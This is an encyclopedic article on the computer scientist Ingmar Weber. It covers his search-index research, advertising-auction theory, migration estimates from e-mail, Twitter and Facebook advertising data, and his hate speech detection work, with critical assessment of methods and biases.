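# Ingmar Weber: career, research and collaborators

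## Weber's career in outline, and his work on search engines and auctions up to 2009

Ingmar Weber (born 1978) is a German computer scientist who studies society through the data people leave online. He trained as a mathematician and wrote his doctorate on the internals of search engines. He later became known for his work on migration, inequality and politics. In April 2025, his page on dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, listed 33 journal articles and 134 conference papers.

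| Years | Place | Post |
|---|---|---|
| to 2007 | Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Saarbrücken | doctoral student |
| about 2007–2009 | École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), Switzerland | postdoc |
| about 2009–2012 | Yahoo Research, Barcelona | research scientist |
| 2012–2022 | Qatar Computing Research Institute, Doha | scientist; research director for social computing from 2017 |
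| since 2022 | Saarland University, Saarbrücken | professor, with an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for AI |

The years 2007, 2012 and 2017 come from the Humboldt Foundation's short profile, *Ingmar Weber*. The dates for Lausanne and Barcelona are calculated from the Cambridge Blog's author note, also titled *Ingmar Weber*, which gives two years at EPFL and three at Yahoo.

His present field is computational social science, the study of society with computer methods and large data sets. Much of its material is digital trace data, the records that people leave by using online services, such as searches, logins and posts. People don't produce these records for research, so a constant worry is selection bias, the error that arises when the people in the data differ from the population being studied. For example, the users of one e-mail service may be younger or richer than the population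 of their country. Precision and recall matter whenever a program sorts people or texts into classes. Precision is the share of a system's hits that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. If a program labels 10 accounts as belonging to migrants and 8 of them do, its precision is 80 per cent. If the data contain 40 migrants' accounts in all, its recall is 20 per cent.

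### Cambridge, Saarbrücken and the CompleteSearch engine

Weber took a BA and an MA in mathematics at Cambridge. Before his doctorate, he interned with companies in public-key cryptography and at the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Mathematics, according to a speaker biography from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. He did his doctoral research at the Max Planck Institute under Hannah Bast, and Saarland University awarded the degree in 2007.

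Weber's 2007 thesis, *Efficient Index Structures for and Applications of the CompleteSearch Engine*, opens by answering the obvious objection that Google had already solved search. Weber replied that Google worked superbly for whole key words, which it was designed to handle, but offered little help with other requests that are just as easy to state, such as finding every document with a word that begins *democra* or all authors who have published at two particular conferences.

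CompleteSearch, the engine that Bast and Weber built at the institute, updated its results with every keystroke. For *information ret*, it showed the best documents so far and a list of ways to finish the last word. The list depended on context, so it could include *retrieval* and *return* but not *retire*, a common word that seldom occurs alongside *information*. Google Suggest, which appeared at about the same time, had the much easier task of completing queries from a ready-made list of popular ones.

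The difficulty lies in the inverted index, the data structure behind all the major search engines of the time. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists every word with the documents that contain it, in sorted order. A search for two whole words is fast, since the engine goes through two lists and keeps the documents that occur in both. But *ret* stands for every word that begins with those letters, perhaps thousands of them, each with its own list. The engine has to compare the list for *information* with each of these lists in turn and then merge the results.

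Call the documents that match the earlier words $D$, the possible completions $W$, and the list for a single word $D_w$. Weber's upper bound on the work is then, up to a constant factor,

$$|D|\cdot|W| \;+\; \sum_{w\in W}|D_w| \;+\; \sum_{w\in W}|D\cap D_w|\cdot\log|W|.$$

The first term covers the repeated passes over $D$, and the last term covers the merging. When the first word is common and the user has typed only one or two letters of the second, the first term approaches the number of documents times the number of distinct words in the collection.

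Bast and Weber published their solution in *Type less, find more* (2006), a paper for the SIGIR conference on information retrieval in Seattle. Their index divides the alphabetical vocabulary into ranges and stores one block for each range instead of a separate list for each word. Each block holds all the document-word pairs for its range, sorted by document number.

Take six documents and four words. *Retail* occurs in documents 2 and 5, *retire* in 5, *retrieval* in 1, 3 and 4, and *return* in 1, 4 and 6. The block looks like this:

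| Document | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | retrieval | return | retail | retrieval | retrieval | return | retail | retire | return |

Suppose that documents 1, 3 and 6 contain *information*. With an inverted index, the engine makes four comparisons, which find nothing for *retail* or *retire*, documents 1 and 3 for *retrieval*, and documents 1 and 6 for *return*. It then has to merge the two results. With the block, it reads the nine entries once, from left to right, and keeps those that belong to documents 1, 3 and 6. This produces the matching documents, already in order, and the two completions worth showing. The saving is trivial with four words but not with four thousand, because the engine still reads $D$ once instead of four thousand times.

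Each entry in the block index takes extra space because it carries a word label as well as a document number, but compression offsets most of the increase. The index stores the gaps between successive document numbers, which are small in a combined list, and gives short codes to words that are frequent within a block. Weber calculated how small ideal compression could make each index. If a block holds $c$ times as many entries as the collection has documents, his bound for the block index exceeds the one for the inverted index by $c/(2\ln 2)$ bits per entry. He recommended a $c$ of about 0.2, which makes the difference roughly a seventh of a bit.

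The structure is called HYB, for hybrid. With one word per block it would be an inverted index, and with all words in a single block it would amount to a compressed copy of the documents. In *The CompleteSearch Engine* (2007), Bast and Weber repeated the main measurements from the SIGIR paper. The last column below is the time within which 99 per cent of queries finished.

| Collection | Index | Size | Average query | 99 per cent within |
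|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeopathy texts (450 MB) | inverted | 70 MB | 0.033 s | 0.384 s |
| | HYB | 62 MB | 0.003 s | 0.026 s |
| English Wikipedia (7.4 GB) | inverted | 2.2 GB | 0.171 s | 2.272 s |
| | HYB | 2.0 GB | 0.055 s | 0.492 s |
| Terabyte, a research benchmark (426 GB) | inverted | 4.6 GB | 0.581 s | 16.83 s |
| | HYB | 4.9 GB | 0.106 s | 0.865 s |

The sizes are about equal, as the theory predicted. Bast and Weber described the gain in speed as an order of magnitude, but the average gain is that large only for the smallest collection. It is about threefold for Wikipedia and between five and sixfold for Terabyte. The slow queries are better evidence for the block index. A wait of 17 seconds is too long for someone who wants a suggestion while typing a word, and the block index cut this to under one second on a single machine.

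Weber repeated the measurements for his thesis, partly on larger collections, and found wider gaps. On Terabyte, he timed queries of several words that the engine could not answer by filtering its previous result. The inverted index took 6.08 seconds on average, of which 5.94 were spent comparing lists. HYB took 0.17 seconds in all. These times agree well with the formula.

Only the homeopathy queries came from real users, 47,509 of them from the engine's own log. Weber generated the Wikipedia queries from random documents and the Terabyte queries from a standard test set. HYB must read at least one full block for every query, however rare the word. The plain inverted index is therefore faster for long, specific word beginnings, and on the homeopathy collection it finished 90 per cent of queries within 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.016 for HYB.

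The thesis presents a second index, AutoTree, which Bast and Weber developed with Christian Worm Mortensen. AutoTree has the more elegant theorem: for realistic collections, its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input and the answer. In direct comparison, it took on average between 1.2 and 4 times as long as HYB, the index CompleteSearch used. It also handled word positions within documents poorly, and phrase search needs these.

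Much of the rest of the thesis, and perhaps its most inventive part, covers other uses of fast completion. Suppose that every article in a collection of research papers contains an artificial word for its conference, such as *conference:sigir*, and one for each author. A user who types *conference:sigir author:* then gets, as completions, everyone who has published at SIGIR. The engine can do the same for a second conference and intersect the two lists to find people who have published at both. A search for single documents cannot find them, because no one paper appeared at both conferences. Debapriyo Majumdar worked with Bast and Weber on suggesting synonyms, and Alexandru Chitea and Fabian Suchanek worked with them on searching for entities, such as people born in a given year. The evidence that these features help users is more limited than the evidence on speed. It consists of one small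 study, with encouraging results, among staff of the institute's helpdesk.

The CompleteSearch engine continued after the thesis. Bast moved to the University of Freiburg, whose *CompleteSearch Quick Intro* explains how to build an index for the engine. One of the doctoral theses she examined there, Celikik's *Efficient Error-Tolerant Search on Large Text Collections* (2013), addresses autocompletion for misspelled queries.

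### Auctions for advertising slots

At EPFL Weber worked on a wider range of topics. He worked with Eda Baykan and Monika Henzinger on guessing a web page's language from its address alone, and with Nikhil Garg on suggesting tags for Flickr photographs. He visited Microsoft Research Cambridge in the summer of 2008. His most mathematical work in these years was on sponsored search, the sale of advertising slots beside search results, with Henzinger, later at the University of Vienna, and Paul Dütting of EPFL.

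*Sponsored Search, Market Equilibria, and the Hungarian Method* (Dütting, Henzinger and Weber, 2009), which appeared at the STACS conference in 2010, considers how to assign advertising slots to bidders and at what prices. It sets three conditions for a good outcome. An outcome is feasible if no bidder makes a loss and every sold slot fetches at least its reserve price. It is envy free, and in this sense stable, if no bidder would prefer a different slot at the current prices. It is bidder optimal if every bidder does at least as well as in any other envy-free outcome.

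In an example with two bidders and two slots, the top slot brings 100 clicks a day and the lower one 50. Bidder A values a click at 3 euros and bidder B at 2, so the top slot is worth 300 euros to A and 200 to B, and the lower slot is worth 150 to A and 100 to B. If A gets the top slot, A is content as long as it costs at most 150 euros more than the lower one, and B does not envy A as long as it costs at least 100 more. Any price difference between 100 and 150 euros is therefore stable, provided neither bidder makes a loss. The lowest stable prices, 100 euros for the top slot and 0 for the lower one, are best for both bidders. If B gets the top slot instead, no prices are stable, because the difference would have to be at least 150 euros and at most 100.

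The Hungarian Method, an algorithm from 1955, finds such prices. Its auction form starts with every price at zero. Here both bidders want the top slot, so its price rises to 100 euros, at which point B is indifferent between the two slots and takes the lower one.

Real advertisers have budgets, which change the calculation. Suppose A refuses to pay 80 euros or more for the top slot. Just below 80, A would still gain over 220 euros from the slot, but at 80 A will not take it. The price therefore rises to 80, A takes the lower slot for free, and B gets the top slot even though A values it more. Dütting and colleagues modified the Hungarian Method to detect such sudden changes. They proved that the modified method always finds a bidder-optimal outcome, in a number of steps at most proportional to $n\cdot k^3$ for $n$ bidders and $k$ slots.

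Under the definition, a bidder with a limit of 5 must pay strictly less than 5, because otherwise a best outcome may not exist. For example, three bidders might value a single slot at 10, two of them with a limit of 5. If those two could pay exactly 5, all three would still want the slot at 5, and any price above 5 could be lowered slightly and still work, so there would be no lowest stable price. Under the strict rule, the price stops at 5 and the third bidder wins. However, if only the two bidders with limits take part, both drop out at 5 and the slot stays unsold, although either would have paid 4.99.

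Budgets also give bidders a reason to lie about their values in some cases, which no method that computes a bidder-optimal outcome can rule out for every input, although any such method does so when there are no budgets. The proof is an example with three bidders and three slots in which honest reports leave the second bidder with a gain of 2. If that bidder falsely reports that the first slot is worthless to it, the gain rises to 4, because its honest bid for the first slot never wins and only sets off a chain of price rises that reaches the slots it can get. Bidders cannot gain by lying when the input is free of certain exact ties between sums of values and limits. How often real bids, typically in round amounts, would meet that condition is an empirical question that the proofs do not answer.

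In the companion paper, "Bidder Optimal Assignments for General Utilities", presented at the WINE workshop in 2009, the same three authors dropped the assumption that a bidder's gain falls in a straight line as the price rises. They proved that a bidder-optimal outcome exists even for quite general curves with several jumps. In 2011 they gave a fast method for computing one when the curves are made of straight pieces, in "An Expressive Mechanism for Auctions on the Web". Theorists still use this work. *An Algorithm for the Assignment Game Beyond Additive Valuations* (2024) cites both the Hungarian Method paper and the one from 2011. By the time most of these papers were published, Weber had moved to Yahoo in Barcelona and begun to study its users' logs.

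## Search logs, e-mail and tweets as evidence about society, 2009 to 2019

Unlike Weber's earlier search engine in Saarbrücken, Yahoo had millions of users who had given their year of birth, gender and postcode when they signed up. Weber and Carlos Castillo, a Yahoo colleague in Barcelona, used these people's searches to study them. They presented "The Demographics of Web Search" in 2010 at the SIGIR conference, where Weber and Bast had introduced their index four years earlier.

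The study combined queries from a large US search engine's log with the age, gender and ZIP code in 28 million users' profiles, and with US census data on each ZIP code, such as income per head. Weber and Castillo could then work out how rich or well educated the areas were that any query came from. A 2010 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The demographics of web search*, listed some of the results. Women who typed *wagner* typically wanted the composer, while men were more likely to want a company that makes paint sprayers. After *hal*, the most likely next word was *lindsey*, for a Christian writer, but in areas with above-average education it was *higdon*, for a writer and runner. This was still research on search, since a search engine could use such differences to rank results and complete queries.

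The study's weak point as evidence about society is that it took income, education and race from users' neighbourhoods, whereas users gave their own age and gender. A query that it linked to African Americans is, strictly, one that people typed in ZIP codes where many African Americans live. Marginal Revolution pointed out that the neighbourhoods with the most lopsided demographics therefore dominate the lists of distinctive queries, and that these neighbourhoods may not represent the group as a whole.

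Weber continued the work with Alejandro Jaimes, also at Yahoo. Their study covers 2.3 million registered users and examines how people search, in addition to who they are and what they look for. Price (2011) reprinted its abstract in *Research Paper*, a notice on a news site for librarians.

### From e-mail to migration rates

Weber's best-known work from his years at Yahoo used e-mail data instead of search logs. Emilio Zagheni, a demographer at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Rostock, wanted better figures on migration. Emigrants often register late in their new country or not at all, and governments disagree about who counts as a migrant. The United States collected many statistics on arrivals but had no system for tracking departures. Yahoo's e-mail service recorded its users' locations in the same way in nearly every country.

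The data covered messages that 43 million account holders sent between September 2009 and June 2011, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's press release *You are where you e-mail* (2012). Each message carried a date and an IP address, which identifies a device on the internet and reveals at least its country. Zagheni and Weber linked these to the birthday and gender the sender had entered when signing up.

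They treated the country from which a user sent the most messages as that user's country of residence. For US emigration, they compared September 2009 to June 2010 with July 2010 to June 2011. If 10,000 women in their late twenties sent most of their messages from the United States in the first period, and 50 of them sent most of their messages from abroad in the second, the group's raw emigration rate would be 0.5 per cent. Repeating the calculation for every age group and both genders gives a curve of emigration by age and sex, which nobody had been able to draw for the United States before. The rule also excludes most holidaymakers, because people rarely send most of their messages for the year while on holiday.

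The raw rates suffer from selection bias. In a group where few people are online, those few tend to be better educated and more mobile than the rest, so their migration rate overstates that of the whole group. Zagheni and Weber multiplied the number of migrants in each group by a correction factor that accounted for how many people of that age and gender used the internet. To set the size of the correction, they compared their e-mail rates with the official rates of about a dozen European countries, where records are fairly reliable. They then applied it to countries without such records. iRevolutions' *Using E-Mail Data to Estimate International Migration Rates* (2012), a blog post by a colleague of Weber's, describes Zagheni and Weber's graphs for the Philippines, in which a grey band marks the size of the correction and the uncorrected rate runs along its upper edge.

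The corrected rates agreed with official figures from the few countries that publish good ones. Zagheni and Weber described their age profiles as "qualitatively consistent" with official sources, which refers more to the shape of the curves than to exact levels. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction was itself based on official rates of this kind. A stricter test would use a country whose figures were not used to set the correction, but the countries that most needed the method had no reliable figures to test it against. The method also assumes that the link between internet use and mobility is much the same in the Philippines as in Europe, which may well be wrong.

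Zagheni and Weber warned that estimates for a single point in time were uncertain, especially for developing countries, and put more trust in comparisons of trends between women and men. A bias that inflates a rate by a similar proportion every year has little effect on a comparison of growth. On that basis, they found that mobility was rising worldwide, and faster among women than among men. They also found that most people who moved from Mexico to the United States had either spent time there beforehand or went back to visit Mexico soon afterwards. People in their thirties crossed the border most, and those aged 50 and over least.

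According to the press release, the researchers had no information about the recipients, subjects or contents of messages, and identifying individuals was impossible. The last claim is too strong, because anyone with another list to match against could use a birthday, a gender and nearly two years of locations to identify at least some frequent travellers. The study also had a scientific weakness, since nobody outside Yahoo could repeat it. Zagheni and Weber themselves, quoted on iRevolutions, called for ways to share company data that would protect privacy and still let others reproduce results.

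*Measuring global migration flows using online data* (2025) continues this approach. It counts Facebook users as migrants if they live in one country for most of a year and in another for most of the next. The weights depend on each country's income level and rate of Facebook use, with a single worldwide adjustment based on official data from New Zealand. Researchers still have to apply a correction from a country with good records to countries without them.

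### Doha and the turn to Twitter

Weber left Yahoo in 2012 for the Qatar Computing Research Institute, where he continued some of his Yahoo work and later directed research on social computing. In *The Mesh of Civilizations and International Email Flows*, State, Park and colleagues (2013) used e-mail traffic between countries to examine Samuel Huntington's thesis that the world's main conflicts are now between cultures and religions. The traffic pattern was consistent with the thesis, although people who write to each other less are not necessarily in conflict. Two of Weber's co-authors on that paper, Yelena Mejova of Yahoo and the Cornell sociologist Michael Macy, went on to work with him regularly.

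Twitter solved the problem of access, because anyone could download public tweets, but it made selection bias worse. In *Inferring International and Internal Migration Patterns from Twitter Data* (2014), Zagheni, Garimella and colleagues began with about 500,000 users in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, who had posted at least one tweet with a location attached. Only about 15,000 of them had posted at least three such tweets in every four-month period from May 2011 to April 2013. The team ran face-recognition software on about 21,500 profile pictures from the larger sample. It classed 63 per cent of the users as male and estimated the average age at 26 for men and just under 20 for women.

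With users like these, Zagheni and colleagues gave up on estimating how many people leave a country in a given year. They asked only whether emigration from one country was rising faster than elsewhere. If $m_c^t$ is the share of country $c$'s Twitter users who leave in period $t$, and $m_{\text{OECD}}^t$ is the average share for all the countries, their measure is

$$\hat\delta = (m_c^t - m_{\text{OECD}}^t) - (m_c^{t-1} - m_{\text{OECD}}^{t-1}).$$

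Suppose the share for Irish users rises from 2 to 3 per cent while the average rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Part of the Irish rise may be due to Twitter attracting more young people, who move more often. If this happened in every country, it raised the average by the same amount, and subtracting the average's rise from the Irish one leaves a relative rise of half a percentage point. The method fails if Twitter's users change in one country but not in the others.

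The results included relative rises in emigration from Spain, Greece and Ireland and a fall from Mexico. The fall continued a trend that the Pew Research Center had found for 2005 to 2010, and official statistics would have shown it only after a long delay. But the samples were small. A country needed only 100 users per period to qualify. At a migration rate of 3 per cent, that means three migrants, so one more or fewer changes the result substantially.

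Kiran Garimella, who worked on the migration study in Doha, had earlier written a paper with Weber and Alaa Batayneh on politics in Egypt, "Secular vs. Islamist Polarization in Egypt on Twitter" (2013). They started from prominent accounts in the secular and Islamist camps and followed retweets to find more supporters of each. They then classified each hashtag by which camp used it more. Their measure of tension, the "polarization barometer", is high when the hashtags in use belong mostly to one camp or the other and low when both camps use the same ones. Over the twelve months they examined, high readings coincided with periods of violence. A single year offers few outbreaks to check the measure against, and a reading that rises during violence cannot warn of it. Street clashes may also raise the reading themselves, by giving each side its own hashtags.

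A single scale from secular to Islamist also misses differences in political opinion. *Content and Network Dynamics Behind Egyptian Political Polarization on Twitter* (Borge-Holthoefer, Magdy and colleagues, 2014), which Weber co-wrote, compared users' place on that scale with what they wrote about the military intervention of 2013 and found a correlation of about 0.6. Islamists were nearly unanimous against the intervention, and most of the mismatches were secular users who did not support it.

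By 2015 there was enough work of this kind to fill a textbook. In *Twitter: A Digital Socioscope*, Mejova, Weber and Macy (2015) collected specialists' chapters on political opinion, economic indicators, happiness in neighbourhoods and public health. The subtitle presents Twitter as an instrument for observing society, an idea Weber returned to in his later plans at Saarland.

### Hate speech

Macy also co-wrote one of Weber's most widely used papers, with the Cornell sociologist Thomas Davidson, who was lead author, and Dana Warmsley, an applied mathematician there. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), they objected that earlier programs treated nearly all foul language as hate. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. Rap lyrics and swearing between friends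 can contain the same words as hate speech without meeting that definition.

The team started with Hatebase, a list of hateful terms compiled by internet users, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had written at least one of them. They then took a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term from those users' 85.4 million tweets. At least three paid online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Tweets without a majority label were dropped, which left 24,802. Only 5 per cent of these were labelled hate speech and 76 per cent offensive, so a program that classed every tweet containing a listed term as hate speech would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

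The classifier used logistic regression, which gives a weight to each feature of a tweet, adds the weights up and turns the total into a probability. The features were mainly words and short phrases, along with grammar, readability, sentiment and counts of things like hashtags. The classifier calculated a probability for each of the three labels and chose the most probable one.

| | Precision | Recall |
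|---|---|---|
| All three labels together | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Hate speech only | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The overall score is high mostly because offensive tweets are easy to recognise and make up three quarters of the data. The percentages imply that the program found about 760 of roughly 1,240 hateful tweets, missed the other 480, and wrongly labelled about 960 tweets as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues counted it as a success that only 5 per cent of the offensive tweets were labelled hate speech. But there were about 15 offensive tweets for every hateful one, so that 5 per cent outnumbered the hateful tweets the program correctly identified.

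The Humboldt Foundation has praised Weber's method for detecting hate speech. Its three labels were a real improvement and deserve that praise more than its classifier does. The classifier made mistakes because it relied on words. It recognised tweets with several racist or homophobic slurs, but it passed as harmless a tweet which said that people who are not Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States, because it contained no slur. It also misclassified a gay man's praise for an openly queer actor. Some errors came from the workers who labelled the tweets, a few of whom had apparently mistaken a joke about curiosity for an attack on a person. The workers also tended to label racist and homophobic terms hateful but sexist ones only offensive, and the program learned to do the same.

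In 2019 Davidson and Weber returned to the data with Debasmita Bhattacharya, a computer scientist at Cornell. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, they trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets: the 2017 collection, one from Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, one from Waseem alone, and one each from groups led by Jennifer Golbeck and Antigoni-Maria Founta. On tweets held out from training, the classifier for the 2017 data had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.53 for hate speech. Both figures are lower than in the original paper, which used more features but also describes training the final model on the whole collection and then using it to label the same tweets.

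To test for racial bias, the team needed tweets by black and white Americans, but Twitter does not record race. They used an existing language model that linked words to census demographics for the places where people tweeted. This gave them 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was typical of black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white ones. They drew a thousand random samples of a thousand tweets from each group and counted how often each classifier applied its negative labels.

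| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Weber and others, 2017 | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta and others | hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Golbeck and others | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| | racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

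Weber's own data produced the largest gap. Davidson and colleagues attributed it partly to how they had collected the tweets. Some terms on the Hatebase list are common in African-American English, so the collection included many tweets in that dialect, often with a negative label. Better-qualified annotators would not necessarily have helped. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled Waseem's tweets, yet the classifier trained on them still classified black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

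These figures show how often the classifiers labelled tweets as abusive. Their error rates are unknown because nobody had read the test tweets to see which were abusive, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote. The team partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. The gap reversed among tweets with the variant of the n-word that ends in *-a*, where the classifier trained on the 2017 data called 58 per cent of the black-aligned tweets hate speech, against 64 per cent of the white-aligned ones. Much of the original disparity therefore seems to come from how often each group uses certain words; this one was fifteen times as common in the black-aligned tweets. Even so, someone who uses the word in a friendly way could still lose an account over it. In the other collections the gaps mostly shrank but often persisted.

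Critics had argued that the 2017 team should never have let workers label that word offensive, because African Americans use it widely. Davidson and colleagues agreed that a system should not penalise African Americans for using the word, but said this did not settle what to do when a white user directs it at a black user. They still considered all five collections useful for research, but warned against using them to take action against users.

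Both papers are now dated because large language models have largely replaced classifiers that weigh individual words. The disagreement over where to draw the line remains. In "Model-Dependent Moderation" (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems, several of them large language models, and found that they often rated the same content differently.

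## Counting migrants and women online with Facebook advertising data, 2016 to 2023

Weber had obtained only small samples of migrants from Twitter. Facebook had 1.9 billion monthly users by 2017, and many had entered a home town and a current city. But outsiders could not see these profiles in bulk, and Facebook's own staff had done the little migration research that used them. Weber and his colleagues used Facebook's tool for advertisers to get data on its users.

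Before charging for an advertisement, Facebook gives the advertiser an audience estimate, the estimated number of users who match the chosen criteria. Researchers can record these estimates without placing an advertisement. Weber (2022), in *Tapping into Facebook's Advertising Audience Estimates*, a talk for researchers, gave the example of women in London aged 25 to 29 who had lived in Poland and used an Apple device. Facebook's estimate was 2,600. Matheus Araujo, one of Weber's collaborators, wrote a free program that requests estimates automatically through Facebook's API, an interface for programs.

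The timing helped, because the audience estimates stayed available after Facebook locked academics out of much of its other data. Weber (2025) called this period the "post-API age" in the slides for another talk, *From Satellites to Social Media*. Facebook presumably kept the estimates because advertisers bring in its money and need them to plan campaigns. The estimates are also less intrusive than e-mail logs, because the researcher sees only totals. Those totals could still be very small in December 2017, when Weber learned that Qatar had 120 married German men aged 30 to 50 on Facebook. By the following summer Facebook was returning 1,000 for any smaller group, to stop advertisers from singling people out.

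### From users to residents

Facebook's audience estimates cover only its users, but demographers want to know about the whole population. Suppose a researcher needs the number of Peruvians in state B, which has no recent survey. The researcher looks up the estimates for two age groups of people from Peru who live in B, then does the same for state A, which has a good survey. The numbers in this example are invented.

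| Peruvians | Facebook estimate | Survey | Survey ÷ Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, under 35 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 |
| State A, 35 and over | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2 |
| State B, under 35 | 3,000 | none | |
| State B, 35 and over | 5,000 | none | |

In A, Facebook counts all of the younger Peruvians but only half of the older ones. Applying the same ratios to B gives 3,000 younger and 10,000 older Peruvians, or 13,000 in total. A cruder correction would use one ratio for all ages, 14,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.4, and give 11,200. If a survey of B later finds 12,500, the first estimate is 4 per cent too high and the second 10 per cent too low.

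This depends on older Peruvians in B using Facebook about as much as those in A. Weber explained the condition in a post for NSMNSS (2018), a network of social media researchers. A model can correct a bias that is the same everywhere, such as a constant share of duplicate and fake accounts, which he put at 13 per cent, or a systematic one, such as one nationality always being less likely to join than another. It cannot correct a bias that changes from place to place, or from month to month, without any pattern.

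### Migrants in the United States

Zagheni, Weber and Gummadi (2017), in *Leveraging Facebook's Advertising Platform to Monitor Stocks of Migrants*, tested the method on the United States, where they could check its estimates. Krishna Gummadi is a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. A stock of migrants is the number of people from one country who live in another at a given time. The earlier e-mail study had instead estimated how many people move in a year.

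Facebook offered advertisers a category called "expats" for 52 countries and territories of origin. It defined them as people whose original country of residence differs from their current one, but did not explain how it identified them. Zagheni and colleagues inferred from a paper by Facebook's researchers that it used the home town and current city in a user's profile, and whether the user had friends in both countries.

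For each state and country of origin, they compared migrants' share of Facebook users with their share of the population in the American Community Survey, a large official sample survey. A straight line relating the two shares explained about 94 per cent of the variation, although Facebook's shares were mostly too low. When they compared 96 countries using World Bank figures instead, Facebook's figures explained only about 60 per cent of the variation, on a logarithmic scale. Facebook's users differ more between countries than between US states.

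The errors followed a pattern. For Mexicans in their early twenties or younger, Facebook matched the survey or came out slightly high, and for older Mexicans it came out too low, in both California and Texas. Among older men from the Philippines it came out too high, again in both states. Zagheni and colleagues built these regularities into a regression:

$$\log A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log F + o + a + \varepsilon$$

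Here $A$ is the survey's count of people of one sex and age group, from one country, in one state, and $F$ is Facebook's count of the same group. The terms $o$ and $a$ correct for country of origin and age group, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The fitted $\beta_1$ was 0.744, so doubling Facebook's count raises the predicted number of people by 67 per cent. The age corrections are large. For the same Facebook count, the model predicts 2.7 times as many people aged 55 to 59 as people aged 20 to 24.

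To test the model, they fitted it to 40 randomly chosen states, predicted the other ten, and repeated this 50 times. Correcting for age and origin reduced the average error from 56 to 37 per cent. That is less encouraging than the 94 per cent, but it matters more to anybody estimating a number for a new place. The two figures are compatible because big communities, such as the Mexicans in California, largely determine where the straight line runs, while the average percentage error gives small communities the same weight as large ones.

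This method's errors are too large for it to replace the survey. In the University of Washington's *Using Facebook data as a real time census* (2017), Zagheni explained that he wanted to use each source to correct the other, because the survey's sample is too small for some groups and Facebook's is too biased for others. *Combining social media and survey data to nowcast migrant stocks* (2020) pursued this idea using repeated Facebook estimates for 90 groups of migrants in every state. Nowcasting means estimating a current figure before the official one is available.

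Zagheni also helped measure how far Facebook's American users differ from the US population. In *How Biased is the Population of Facebook Users?*, Ribeiro, Benevenuto and Zagheni (2020) found more Facebook users aged 20 to 39 than there were people of that age in the census, perhaps because some users have several accounts. Among users over 65, women outnumbered men by 62 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the population. Facebook had already responded to complaints about such figures by saying that its estimates "are not designed to match population or census estimates".

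Facebook's basic labels for its users are fairly accurate. In a survey in several countries, it had their sex, age and region right in 86 to 93 per cent of cases, according to *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (Bosco, Grubanov-Boskovic and colleagues, 2022), a European Commission report on which Weber commented before publication. Country of origin is harder to get right because Facebook often has to infer it. The report concludes that the estimates "cannot replace official statistics", because the users are unrepresentative and Facebook's undisclosed methods may change.

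### The digital gender gap

Weber's next large project used the simplest of these labels, sex. The digital gender gap is the difference between women and men in access to or use of digital technology. In his 2022 talk, Weber said there was one woman online for every three men in Niger and one for every two in Iraq. Official data on the gap existed for only half the world's countries.

In 2018, Weber published "Using Facebook ad data to track the global digital gender gap" with Masoomali Fatehkia, a colleague in Doha, and Ridhi Kashyap, a demographer at Oxford. They calculated the ratio of women to men among each country's Facebook users. For example, the ratio is 0.5 in a country with equal numbers of women and men where Facebook counts 2 million female users and 4 million male users. This ratio can differ from the gap in internet access because women may go online without using Facebook,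 or hide their sex there. The researchers therefore fitted a regression to the countries with official figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, and used it to predict the gap in the others. Facebook data predicted the official gaps in internet access better than indicators of a country's general development and gender equality did, and a model that used both predicted them best.

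Fatehkia's work covers 193 countries, according to Bertè, Kalimeri and Paolotti (2023) in *Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates*. Garcia, Kassa and colleagues (2019) report in *Analyzing gender inequality through large-scale Facebook advertising data* that earlier estimates of internet and mobile phone gaps from this source explained 69 per cent of the variation in the ITU's figures. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a country with a severe gap from one with a mild gap, but not to rank two similar countries. As in the e-mail study, the correction may not hold in countries without official figures, which are disproportionately poor.

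Garcia and colleagues, working independently of Weber's group, measured how far men's activity on Facebook exceeded women's among 1.4 billion users in 217 countries, and tried to explain this gap by other inequalities. A regression on four gender equality scores from the World Economic Forum, with controls such as internet access and population, explained 74 per cent of the variation in countries' ranks on the gap. Equality in education mattered most, while equality in politics made no clear difference.

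Garcia and colleagues were a second team using the same data source, so a fault in Facebook's figures would have misled both teams. They checked for this by comparing their Facebook figures with two international surveys. For the countries those surveys covered, the Facebook figures agreed with the surveys about as well as the surveys agreed with each other. Their evidence linking the Facebook gap to later economic change is weaker. Countries with a small gap in 2015 moved somewhat faster towards economic equality in 2016, but the gap accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in that change.

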